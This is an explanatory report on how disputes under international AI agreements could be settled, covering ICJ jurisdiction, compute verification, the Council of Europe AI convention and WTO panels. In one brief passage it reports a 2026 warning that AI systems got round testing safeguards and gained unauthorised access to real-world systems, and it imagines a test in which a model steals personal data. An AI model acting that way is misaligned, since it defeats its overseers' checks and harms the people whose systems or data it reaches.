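# Dispute settlement in international AI agreements: binding and advisory findings, and who may bring a case

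## What a treaty dispute is, and what makes a finding binding

International dispute settlement covers the procedures states use to resolve disagreements about what they owe one another. A treaty dispute is a disagreement among the parties to a treaty (the states or organisations it binds) about what its terms mean, how they apply, or whether one party has kept them. *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties* (Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang, 2018) examined 236 multilateral treaties for which the UN Secretary-General acts as depositary and found that 178 of them, about 75%, had a clause on settling disputes. Some of these clauses only call for talks between the parties, while others let one party take another to court.

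An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need a procedure for verification disputes, which are disagreements over whether the evidence shows that a party kept or broke a commitment. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used to train any one AI model and requires each party to declare its large training runs. One government concludes, from satellite images and a defector's account, that a rival has carried out a run it never declared, and the rival denies it. No court has automatic authority over either government, so a judge or arbitrator can decide the matter only if both have agreed to that, in the treaty itself, in some earlier instrument, or after the dispute has begun.

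A finding may be binding or advisory. A binding finding is a decision that the parties have a legal duty to accept. An advisory finding is an opinion or recommendation that creates no such duty, even if it carries great political weight.

### How much control the parties give up

Article 33, in Chapter VI of the UN Charter, gives the standard list of methods for settling disputes between states. The list runs from negotiation to judicial settlement and ends with "other peaceful means of their own choice". States whose dispute could endanger international peace must first try to settle it by such means, but they may choose which to use. The methods differ mainly in how much control over the outcome the disputants give up.

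In negotiation, neither government can lose anything unless it agrees to. Good offices, which Article 33 omits but many treaties include, add an outsider who gets the two sides talking but offers no view on the merits. A mediator also helps them work towards terms. Fact-finding (the Charter's "enquiry") is the first of these methods to take something of substance out of the disputants' control. An outside body establishes what happened, and although the disputants may be free to ignore its report, they don't control what it contains. In conciliation, a third party examines the whole dispute and proposes terms that the disputants may refuse. In arbitration, judges whom the disputants choose, or whom someone else appoints for the case, give a binding decision. A court also gives a binding decision, but its judges are already in place and, as Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang note, its rules of procedure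 are stricter.

The far end of the range is a decision by a political body, such as the UN Security Council or a conference of all the treaty's parties. Its members can vote on interest as well as on law, they need not give legal reasons, and the accused state may have no vote. How much control a state loses depends on the body's powers. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, the Security Council may investigate a dispute (Article 34), but it can then only recommend a procedure (Article 36) or terms of settlement (Article 37). Under Article 36, legal disputes should also generally go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). To make a binding decision, the Council must use its separate powers under Chapter VII, where any of the five permanent members can veto the text. Those members include the United States, China and Russia, three of the governments that an AI treaty would most need.

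A compulsory procedure does not always produce a binding result. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang call a procedure compulsory if one party can start it without the other's further consent, because the other already consented by joining the treaty. Under Article 14 of the 2003 agreement on the Asian Highway Network, for example, any party to a dispute can require conciliation even if the other objects. If they cannot agree on a conciliator within three months, the UN Secretary-General may appoint one. But the conciliator's recommendation does not bind the parties, who only have to use it as the basis for reconsidering the dispute.

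Strong wording is not a reliable guide either. Under the 1985 convention against apartheid in sports, disputes "shall" go to the ICJ, but only with the mutual consent of the states concerned, so the accused state can refuse.

The record on weapons treaties is discouraging for anyone drafting an AI treaty. Nearly all the disarmament treaties in Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang's sample have a dispute clause (the exceptions are the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons and its protocols), but most have no compulsory procedure before a third party. States that joined those treaties accepted limits on their arsenals but kept the power to decide whether an outsider could examine a complaint. The sample leaves out bilateral arms treaties, so it doesn't cover how the two largest nuclear powers handled disputes with each other.

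### What happened, whether it was a breach, and what follows

A ruling against a state involves three separate decisions: what happened, whether those facts amount to a breach, and what the remedy should be. Deciding whether there was a breach requires interpreting the treaty. The remedy may be that the violator must stop, pay, submit to more inspections or lose some benefit of the treaty.

The ICJ's Statute separately lists four kinds of legal dispute: the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, the existence of a fact that would constitute a breach, and the nature or extent of the reparation. Many of the national texts in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* repeat this list.

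A court usually decides the facts, whether they amount to a breach, and the remedy together. A treaty can instead assign these questions to different bodies and give each answer a different legal force. Its parties might agree in advance to accept a technical inspectorate's measurement of a training run as final, then vote among themselves on whether there was a breach, with the vote able only to recommend a remedy. Or they might treat the inspectorate's report as advisory and let arbitrators hear the evidence afresh.

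Which decision matters most depends on how the parties wrote the rule. If the rule is a numerical cap, whoever measures the training run has almost decided the case, because any figure above the cap is a breach. If the rule is to test a model "adequately" before release, everyone may agree on which tests the developer ran and still disagree about whether there was a breach. A drafter who makes only the fact-finding binding therefore concedes much more under a cap than under a standard of adequacy.

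### Consent at the International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the 15 judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. All 193 UN members are parties to the Court's Statute, according to a 2025 UN document. Membership gives a state access to the Court but doesn't by itself let other states sue it there. The ICJ's *How the Court Works* (2023) explains that the Court can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction.

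States can consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice by special agreement, which refers an existing dispute to the Court. They can also consent through a clause in a treaty. Under Article IX of the Genocide Convention, for example, any party to a dispute about that convention may take it to the Court. Or a state can file a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute, accepting what is called compulsory jurisdiction, although filing is voluntary. The Court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) describes the effect as reciprocal: the state may sue others that have accepted the same obligation, and undertakes to appear if they sue it. Iceland deposited a declaration on 26 February 2026, bringing the number of states with declarations to 75, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief*.

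The United States, China and Russia have no declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States filed one in 1946 and gave notice of its termination in October 1985. China's previous government also made one in 1946, but the People's Republic told the UN in December 1972 that it did not recognise it. Russia is not on the UN's list of declarations. France ended its declaration in 1974, which leaves the United Kingdom as the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force. The British declaration excludes disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless all the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also consented and joined the proceedings. A government could use similar wording to protect its AI programme.

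A state can also consent after someone has sued it. The applicant files without naming any basis for jurisdiction, and the case proceeds only if the other state agrees. In April 2003 France consented to an application that the Republic of the Congo had filed the previous December, the first such consent under the Court's current rule, according to an old handbook of the International Court of Justice. More often, perhaps, the accused state has no reason to consent. In September 2025 Mali filed an application over a reconnaissance drone that, it alleged, Algerian forces had destroyed over Malian territory. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025), the Court sent the application to Algeria and did not enter it on its General List of cases. An accusation about a hidden training run would have much the same result if the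 accused state had not consented.

For the leading AI powers, then, jurisdiction would almost certainly have to come from a clause in the AI treaty. The clause could bind every party except those that opt out when they join, or bind only those that opt in. Existing treaties include both designs. The treaty would also need a separate rule on standing, the right to start a procedure against a party. A government outside the compulsory system can still choose to use the Court. The NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026) reports that the United States filed a declaration of intervention in South Africa's genocide case against Israel on 12 March 2026.

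### Judgments and advisory opinions

A judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in a dispute between states binds only those states, and Article 94 of the UN Charter obliges them to comply. They cannot appeal, according to the Court's *The Court at a glance*, but a party may ask the Court to interpret the judgment, or to revise it if a decisive fact emerges that the Court did not know. Revision would matter in a case about a covert programme, where the best evidence may appear years later.

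An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a UN organ or specialised agency. States cannot request one. The opinion is not binding, and the body that asked may choose whether to act on it, although a few instruments do give opinions binding force. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) cites the convention on the UN's privileges and immunities as an example. John Bassett Moore, a judge on the ICJ's predecessor, disliked advisory opinions. *Lawmaking through advisory opinions* quotes his complaint that a court would rank below a conciliation tribunal if recipients could freely reject its advice.

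Moore underrates what an advisory opinion can do. On 23 July 2025 the Court unanimously gave the opinion on climate change that the General Assembly had requested in 2023. The NUS Centre for International Law's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025) summarises the Court's view that the climate treaties impose binding obligations on their parties. Although the opinion is advisory, the treaty duties it describes are binding, and a government that ignores it still has to explain why it reads the treaties differently.

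Some lawyers object to advisory opinions because the Court can give one without the consent of the states concerned. Sparks (2022) argues that if the absence of a third state's consent can bar a case between two others, it should also bar an advisory opinion that touches that state's legal interests, and that the difference isn't justified by opinions being non-binding. If the General Assembly asked the Court for an opinion on an AI power's conduct, that state would surely make the same argument. It would have less to fear on the facts, because an advisory opinion suits a question such as whether a treaty's cap covers a certain kind of training, but is a poor way to discover what happened inside a data centre whose owner won't cooperate.

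### Why a binding ruling may change nothing on the ground

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in April 2026 that respect for the ICJ's rulings is mandatory under the Charter, as Radio Algérie's *Guterres Emphasizes the Mandatory Respect for the Rulings* (2026) reports. He is legally right, but the Court has no police to enforce its rulings. If the losing state does not comply, the winner's only formal recourse is the Security Council, and this is unavailable in practice if the loser or a close ally holds a veto there.

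Figures on compliance differ widely. *The International Court of Justice*, an older general account, reports compliance problems with only about five of the Court's first 79 judgments. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts non-compliance at around half of the cases since 2001 in which the Court ordered provisional measures (interim orders to protect rights while a case is under way). The kind of case probably explains much of the gap. States that agree to send a border dispute to the Court have often already decided that they can accept losing, whereas interim orders tend to come during a war or crisis, against a government that never wanted to be in court. A dispute over a secret AI programme would be more like the cases with interim orders.

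According to Völkerrechtsblog, states have always submitted a compliance report when the Court ordered one, even when they disobeyed the substance of the order. AI negotiators might find this useful.

A binding finding changes a state's legal position even if the state defies it. Defying the finding is a second breach, and the state can no longer claim that the first is an open question. After an advisory finding, the state can still make that claim, though it may or may not help politically.

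### What there would be to verify, and to argue about

Verification means checking that the parties follow the agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things that states might check: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a training run above an agreed threshold, and whether a safety test was carried out on the real model. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must confirm that a state has accurately described its declared uses of computing power, and must rule out large undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

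Compute accounting is one of the main verification techniques. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the entries, for example by re-running a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. In an invented example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 95% of them, 360,000 are left over. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, those hours could supply about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by the total it uses. If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, the site's leftover compute appears too small for a violation. But twenty such sites could just about reach the cap by pooling their leftovers, and Scher and Thiergart treat such distributed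 training as one of the central difficulties.

The dispute in the example is about facts, because the parties disagree over what the chips did in the unexplained hours. They could as easily disagree over what the treaty means. For instance, they might dispute whether work at twenty sites counts as one training run, or whether the cap applies only to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, or also to later stages that refine the model. More inspections won't answer these questions of meaning, but a court or a panel of lawyers might be able to without visiting a data centre.

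Factual disputes would be harder for an outsider to settle, at least in a treaty's early years. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, evaders could get around checks built into or attached to chips. The methods closest to ready are national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence is also harder for third parties to verify. An accusing government might have convincing evidence but be unwilling to show a neutral panel how it got it.

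Other disputes are over access. The accused state refuses to admit inspectors, or admits them but withholds the logs, perhaps citing trade secrets or national security. A refusal proves nothing about the training run, but Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can define non-cooperation as a procedural violation in its own right. They add that other states may presume the refusal hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The panel then has a much easier question of fact to settle, since everyone can see whether the inspectors got in, but it still needs a rule on when a state may legitimately refuse.

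## The Council of Europe convention and the AI clauses in digital trade agreements

The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, leaves the parties to settle any dispute among themselves. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), a Council of Europe committee drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven signatories signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU.

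The parties to the Council of Europe convention undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no cap on computing power and creates no inspectorate. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain measures" for purposes such as equality or privacy, so a dispute would usually be about whether a government had done enough.

### What Article 29 requires

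Article 29 requires parties that disagree over the convention's interpretation or application to "seek a settlement" through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose (Council of the European Union, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2024). A government can comply by negotiating in good faith without conceding anything. The article sets no deadline, neither side can demand a panel, and a binding ruling is possible only if both agree to seek one.

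Parties in a dispute over the Council of Europe convention can, among other means, use the Conference of the Parties, a political body in which every party has a seat. The Conference can help towards the "friendly settlement" of a dispute about how a party applies the convention (Article 23(2)(e)) and make "specific recommendations" on interpretation and application (Article 23(2)(c)), so any finding it makes is advisory.

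A complaining government cannot be sure that the Conference will meet. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, but is obliged to do so only if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers (where the member governments sit) requests it. The convention also has no voting rule for recommendations. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any party could block a rule that allowed recommendations over the accused party's objection.

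If Norway believed that a British agency's AI system discriminated against Norwegians applying for residence, it could ask for talks. If these failed, it could ask the Secretary General to call a meeting of the Conference, or seek support for one from a majority of the parties. The Conference might then recommend a reading of the equality article that favours Norway, but Britain could reject it, and the convention provides no further steps.

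Article 29 does not rule out the International Court of Justice. Britain has accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and a complainant that had also accepted it might try to sue there, though conditions in either state's declaration could prevent the Court from hearing the case.

The only penalty the Conference can impose is to restrict a state's participation, for reasons unrelated to AI. It may do this to a state that has ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe because of a serious violation of the organisation's Statute, or to a non-member with which the Committee of Ministers has cut relations on similar grounds. A party unhappy with the course of a dispute can also leave the convention on three to four months' notice.

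### Matters that can hardly become a dispute

Article 3 excludes from the convention much of what governments would most want to argue about. The convention does not cover matters of national defence at all. A party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

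An undeclared training run would probably fall under one of these exclusions, whoever carried it out. If the armed forces ran it, it is a defence matter. If an intelligence agency did, the government can invoke national security. If a company trained the model and has not released it, the work is research and development.

The exception for testing does leave room for a complaint. In September 2026 a group of political leaders warned that AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). A test that ended with a model stealing personal data from another country could well count as interference with human rights. If a private company ran the test, however, the complaint would be harder to make. A party must "address" the risks that companies create,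 but it can choose whether to apply the convention's main chapters to them or to take "other appropriate measures", and it may change that choice at any time.

Article 3 doesn't specify who decides whether an activity is a matter of national security. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December still contained alternative wordings. One would have covered only "essential" national security interests. Another would have protected any measure that a party "determines" to be necessary, which comes close to letting the accused government judge its own case. The final text uses neither word, so an outside judge could in principle test a claim of national security, but the convention doesn't provide for one. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which went to the member governments in March, already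 contained the exclusions in their final form.

### Reports and domestic watchdogs

The convention has two substitutes for a procedure between states, the first of which is reporting. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must tell the Conference what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to deal with risks from private companies (Article 24). The negotiators added this duty late, since the December 2023 draft has no such article. Each government reports on itself, and the convention doesn't appoint anyone to check the result. The report might still help a complainant, because a government that has described its safeguards in writing can't easily deny later that they were meant to exist.

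The second substitute is domestic oversight. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one independent and impartial body, with enough powers, expertise and money, to oversee that party's own compliance. The European Commission expects the EU to implement the convention exclusively through existing EU law, chiefly the AI Act, which has its own enforcement system.

Article 14 also requires that the people concerned have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities about violations of their human rights. So a person harmed by an AI system may have more recourse than a foreign government does. The Norwegian applicant could complain to a British regulator, but the convention gives Norway no right to do so.

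Members of the Council of Europe are also subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which can issue a binding judgment if the same conduct violates the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) wanted the court's standards to guide the interpretation of "democratic institutions and processes" and "the rule of law" in the AI convention. But the court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Japan or Canada, non-members that helped draft the AI convention.

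### The arbitration wording in the earlier drafts

The dispute clause looked stronger in the early drafts. Under Article 22 of the "zero draft" of 30 June 2022 (Council of Europe, 2022), a dispute that the parties could not resolve in their joint consultations went on to negotiation or other peaceful means, including an arbitral tribunal "whose decisions shall be binding" and the International Court of Justice. Article 32 of the revised draft (Council of Europe, 2023) had the same wording.

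Both drafts added that the choice was "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned", so a government that didn't want to face a tribunal could withhold its agreement, just as it can now. The references to arbitration and the Court had gone by December 2023, but their removal didn't change how well an accused state was protected. The main effect was that the text no longer prompted states in a dispute to consider a tribunal.

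The December draft still required the parties to try the Conference first, but in the final version the Conference is one option among several. The draft also would have barred EU members from using Article 29 against one another. The final text drops that bar, but Article 27 requires EU members to apply EU rules among themselves, so disputes between them would mostly stay inside the EU's legal system.

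The final text is slightly firmer on one point. The early drafts let the parties jointly express "an opinion" on interpretation, but the Conference can now make recommendations, so a government can at least learn what the others think it should do.

For anyone hoping to bring a case, the weakening of the duties themselves was a bigger loss. The zero draft contained outright bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring and on public authorities using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions. Evidence can show whether a police force uses such a system. The revised draft required only that each party "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban on certain applications. The final convention requires each party to "assess the need" for one. A government can satisfy that duty by holding a review and deciding to do nothing, so even a court with full powers would have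 little to rule on.

### Signatures and ratification

A signatory becomes a party to the convention only after it ratifies it or accepts it in some equivalent way. Once five signatories have done this, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, a three-month waiting period begins. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after that period ends. On that wording, the EU could count toward the five but not toward the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

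Armenia signed the convention on 28 January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026), and Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists Japan and Canada among the signatories. In the EU, the Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025, and the European Parliament later gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the EU, where the EU's governments vote, still had to give final approval, as SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* noted. The Parliament's vote therefore did not make the EU a party or bring the convention into force.

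Even if ratification were quick, the procedure would remain untested for some time. The Conference has a year from entry into force to adopt its rules, and a state that became a party at the end of 2026 would have until the end of 2028 to file its first report.

### An AI article that could reach arbitrators

Digital trade agreements cover matters such as data flows and electronic contracts, and some now have an article on AI. An early example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined. In Article 8.2, the parties "recognise" the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for AI and "acknowledge" the benefits of aligning them internationally. Their strongest commitment is that they "shall endeavour" to promote the adoption of such frameworks and to take internationally recognised principles into consideration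 when adopting them.

The agreement also provides for mediation and arbitration. An annex excludes four articles from these procedures, including those on cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities. The AI article is not among the four, so a complaint about it could in principle go to arbitration.

Such a complaint seems unlikely to succeed. The complainant would have to show that the other government had not tried, and a published guideline and a few workshops might be a full defence. Perhaps the parties were willing to leave this article open to arbitration because it requires so little of them. They were more careful with data flows, where an adverse ruling could force a government to change its law.

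The Council of Europe's convention contains some real obligations, such as the duty to set up an independent oversight body, but neither party to a dispute can insist on a ruling on them. The trade agreement provides for arbitration, but its AI article contains almost nothing that arbitrators could enforce.

### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The declaration on AI safety that France led on 9 November 2026 contains no binding duties and no procedure. The Élysée presents it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch publication lists nine governments, including those of France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

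Some of the promises are specific. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They list verification among the areas where results are urgent, and see value in strengthening the existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents. But nobody is assigned to decide whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and a new cooperation mechanism for incidents is only an idea to explore. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. These are the closest thing in the text to a complaints procedure, but they give signatories no rights against one another.

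Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the declaration, but their home country, the United States, had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. If one of these companies hid a known risk, the other signatories could not hold the United States to a declaration it had not signed. They could criticise the company publicly or use any national law they have. China, Google and Meta had not signed either.

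### What soft clauses gain and lose

The main argument for soft clauses is that more states will join. GPD (2023), a digital rights organisation that observed the convention's drafting, thought the convention could become a global standard because countries such as the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan could sign it, and all four did. The United States, which no longer accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, would surely have been less willing to sign a convention that let any party take it to a tribunal.

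Weak enforcement may be a condition for getting the leading AI powers to join, but it plainly isn't enough. A signature without ratification creates no duty to carry out the convention. China took no part in the drafting and could join only if invited with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The Paris declaration was non-binding and had no tribunal, yet the United States and China did not join it. Neither was represented among the 22 leaders who backed the September statement, which was also non-binding and called for UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification.

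Soft clauses also give governments time to learn. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). That is sensible while nobody is certain which safety tests work. A binding ruling in 2026 on what counts as adequate testing might look mistaken two years later, and the losing state would still have to obey it.

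Critics reply that voluntary promises have already failed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the Paris declaration's content, but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow up. Criticism of the convention is more about its coverage. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), civil society groups asked for no blanket exemptions for defence or national security. The final text excludes defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to national security. The Parliamentary Assembly also regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports.

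For verification disputes, the critics of the exclusions have the better case. Strengthening Article 29 would make no difference to a secret military training run, because the convention doesn't apply to it. But even a rule that covered such a run would achieve little if the accused government could block the case by refusing to agree to a tribunal.

The convention's preamble describes it as a framework that further instruments may supplement. A compulsory dispute procedure could be added by amendment, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so a single government could block it. A separate protocol would avoid this problem because it would bind only the states that joined it. However, the states most likely to breach the convention could stay out, and the others would still have no way to bring a case against them.

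## World Trade Organization panels: from blockable reports to binding rulings

Trade law shows what can happen when an accused government loses the power to block a ruling. From 1948, governments brought trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which let the losing side stop a ruling from becoming binding. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced that system in January 1995 and removed the veto. WTO disputes mostly concern tariffs, quotas and subsidies, which are very different from hidden training runs, but few other treaty systems have handled so many cases both with and without a veto.

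### The change of 1995

Under both the GATT and the WTO, a complaining government can ask for a panel, normally of three people, to hear the case and write a report. The report is not binding until the member governments adopt it at a joint meeting. Under the GATT, they adopted reports by positive consensus, so any member, including the government that had lost, could block one. The United States blocked a ruling on DISC, its tax break for exporters, for four years in this way.

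Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, set up a panel (Article 6), adopt its report (Article 16) and authorise retaliation (Article 22) unless everyone present agrees not to, a rule known as negative consensus. A government that wants to stop a ruling against it therefore has to persuade all the others, including the winner. Most other decisions, including the appointment of appeal judges, still need positive consensus.

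Article 23 of the Understanding also bars members from deciding for themselves that another member has broken the rules. They must use the dispute procedure instead. In an AI treaty, a similar clause would stop a government, at least legally, from treating its own satellite analysis as proof of a rival's breach.

### How complainants fared under the GATT

The standard count of GATT cases, *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993), covers 207 complaints that governments filed between 1948 and the end of 1989. Of these, 88 led to a legal ruling. The defendant settled or conceded in 64, and the complainant withdrew or gave up in the remaining 55.

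The complainant won 68 of the 88 rulings. In the 67 wins with a known result, it got full satisfaction 45 times and partial satisfaction 15 times, a combined rate of 90%, even though the loser could have blocked the ruling. This rate overstates the rulings' effect, because in eight of the 45 cases the offending measure disappeared for unrelated reasons. The rate of full compliance in response to the ruling was 55%.

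Hudec and colleagues then added the settled cases and nine abandoned complaints that they judged to have been valid. This gave 139 valid complaints, of which 60% ended in full satisfaction, 29% in partial satisfaction and 12% in failure. The nine came from 27 complaints that governments had dropped at an impasse or after giving in to the defendant. For the other 18, the record was too thin to establish that the complaint was valid.

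The veto did less visible harm than one might expect. The members voted on a panel's findings in 63 cases and upheld the panel in 58. They never acted on another 17 panel reports, usually because the disputants had settled. Some of those settlements were hard to reach, including those over European subsidies for pasta, canned fruit and Airbus, but Hudec and colleagues count all three cases as at least partial successes.

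Economic pressure accounted for half of the 16 failures. In these cases the defendant imposed an illegal trade restriction to force a concession, and lifted it only once the complainant gave way. In 1987, for example, the United States put tariffs on Japanese goods to get better access to Japan's semiconductor market. Japan complained to the GATT, then dropped the case and met the American demand. A rule of negative consensus wouldn't have helped Japan much, since the case never reached a ruling.

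The share of valid complaints with a positive result also fell over time, from 97% in the first three decades to 81% in the 1980s. All seven complaints that failed after a winning ruling date from the 1980s. The defendant was the United States in four of them, Canada in two and the European Community in one. Hudec and colleagues suggest that results worsened because governments had begun to challenge measures with strong domestic support and because the US Congress was demanding a more aggressive trade policy.

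Rulings against tariffs never ended in failure. The authors point out that a tariff is a number, which leaves a government little room to hide a violation, and that tariffs are usually easy to change. Violations of a cap on training compute may be easier to hide, even though the cap is also a number, because importers know what tariff they pay, whereas a government may be the only one that knows how large its training run was.

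### Whether the WTO did better

The evidence that compliance improved after rulings became binding in 1995 is weaker than one might expect. In the WTO's early years, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that members had complied in 75% of the cases involving the United States, slightly better than under the GATT. This is lower than Hudec's 90% for the GATT, so the two figures evidently measure different things.

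Other figures show who wins. IELP Blog's *Why Do WTO Complaints Fail?* (2014) reported a finding of at least one violation in about 90% of WTO cases and listed only 15 that the complainant lost outright. Bown (2004) found that panels had cleared the defendant in only nine of more than a hundred GATT and WTO cases. Hudec counted more complainant losses under GATT, 20 out of 88, partly because he included rulings in which the panel said it could not decide.

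The two groups of cases also differ in ways that no count can easily correct:

- Governments choose their cases with the rules in mind. A complainant that expected a veto under the GATT might not have filed at all, while under the WTO it would, so the WTO probably hears more of the hard cases. An unchanged compliance rate could then hide a real improvement.
- A defendant that knows it cannot block a ruling has more reason to settle early. The cases that still reach a panel may be the ones in which the defendant is most attached to its measure.
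- The WTO's rules extend to services and intellectual property, which the GATT did not cover.
- Researchers don't agree on what counts as a dispute. The WTO's *GATT disputes* lists 316 between 1948 and 1995, far more than the five or so extra years can account for by themselves.

It is also unclear whether states comply because rulings are binding. Bown (2004), in a separate article on developing countries, notes that economists suspect compliance still depends on power under the WTO, because the complainant's own threat to retaliate ultimately backs a ruling. Hudec had reached a similar view of the GATT, where strong countries did better as both complainants and defendants.

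The reform guaranteed complainants a ruling, at least while the appeal system worked, but it is much harder to show that it made losing governments more likely to comply with rulings. The GATT record is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, since governments usually changed their conduct after rulings they could have blocked. But they had a trading relationship to protect and would soon be complainants themselves, and the stakes in a single case were often small.

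### A WTO case from complaint to retaliation

Any member can start a case, and since the 1997 *Bananas* ruling it has not had to show much trade interest of its own. The Understanding then sets a deadline for nearly every step.

| Step | Time allowed | What the accused government can do to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | Reply within 10 days and talks within 30; the complainant may request a panel after 60 | Nothing; if it refuses to talk, the complainant can request a panel sooner |
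| Setting up the panel | By the second meeting with the request on the agenda | Object at the first meeting only |
| Choosing panellists | 20 days to agree; the Director-General then chooses if either side asks | Oppose a nominee for "compelling reasons" |
| Panel report | Six months as a rule; no more than nine from the panel's creation | Nothing |
| Adoption | Within 60 days of circulation | Appeal |
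| Appeal | 60 days as a rule, 90 at most; adoption within another 30 | Nothing, if there are judges to hear it |
| Time to comply | A "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months | Ask for longer; an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree |
| Compliance panel | 90 days | Nothing |
| Authorised retaliation | 30 days after the period for compliance ends, or 60 with arbitration | Contest the amount, or in some cases the choice of sector |

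If a case includes an appeal and the loser gets the full 15 months to comply, the timetable allows about two and a half years from the first complaint, and many cases have taken longer. A large training run could begin and end before the panel met. The Understanding has a faster track for urgent cases, including those about perishable goods. The complainant can ask for a panel after 20 days, and the panel aims to report within three months. AI negotiators could copy this, though even three months is a long time to wait for an order to halt a run.

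The last two deadlines in the table conflict. The winner is supposed to get permission to retaliate within 30 days of the end of the compliance period, but a panel needs 90 days to decide whether the loser has complied. Disputants usually agree in advance which comes first, though a drafter could avoid the problem with one sentence.

### Experts and secret evidence

A panel can ask any person or body for information and technical advice (Article 13). It can also request a written report from an expert review group on a disputed scientific or technical fact. Citizens of the disputing states normally cannot serve in the group, and those states' officials never can. The group's report is advisory, so the panel still makes the finding. In the 1990s dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle, the panel preferred to question scientists individually.

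A WTO panel's findings of fact are close to final, because an appeal covers only issues of law. If an AI treaty used the same division, its panel would make the final decision on how much compute a training run used, and the appeal judges could decide only whether the compute cap applied to that run.

A WTO panel can't compel a government to hand over information. Members "should respond promptly and fully" to a request, and in a 1999 case about Canadian aircraft the Appellate Body held that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. Such inferences resemble the presumption against uncooperative states that Baker and colleagues describe for AI verification.

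Secret evidence is a bigger obstacle, because Article 18 prohibits either side from communicating privately with the panel about the case, and each side receives whatever the other submits. The recipient must keep confidential material secret but can still read it. A government that wanted to use another government's intercepted messages to prove a hidden training run would have to show that government the messages.

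Trade panels can work despite this because they mostly judge published laws and tariffs. The two sides agree on what the measure is and argue about whether the rules permit it.

### Remedies that look forward

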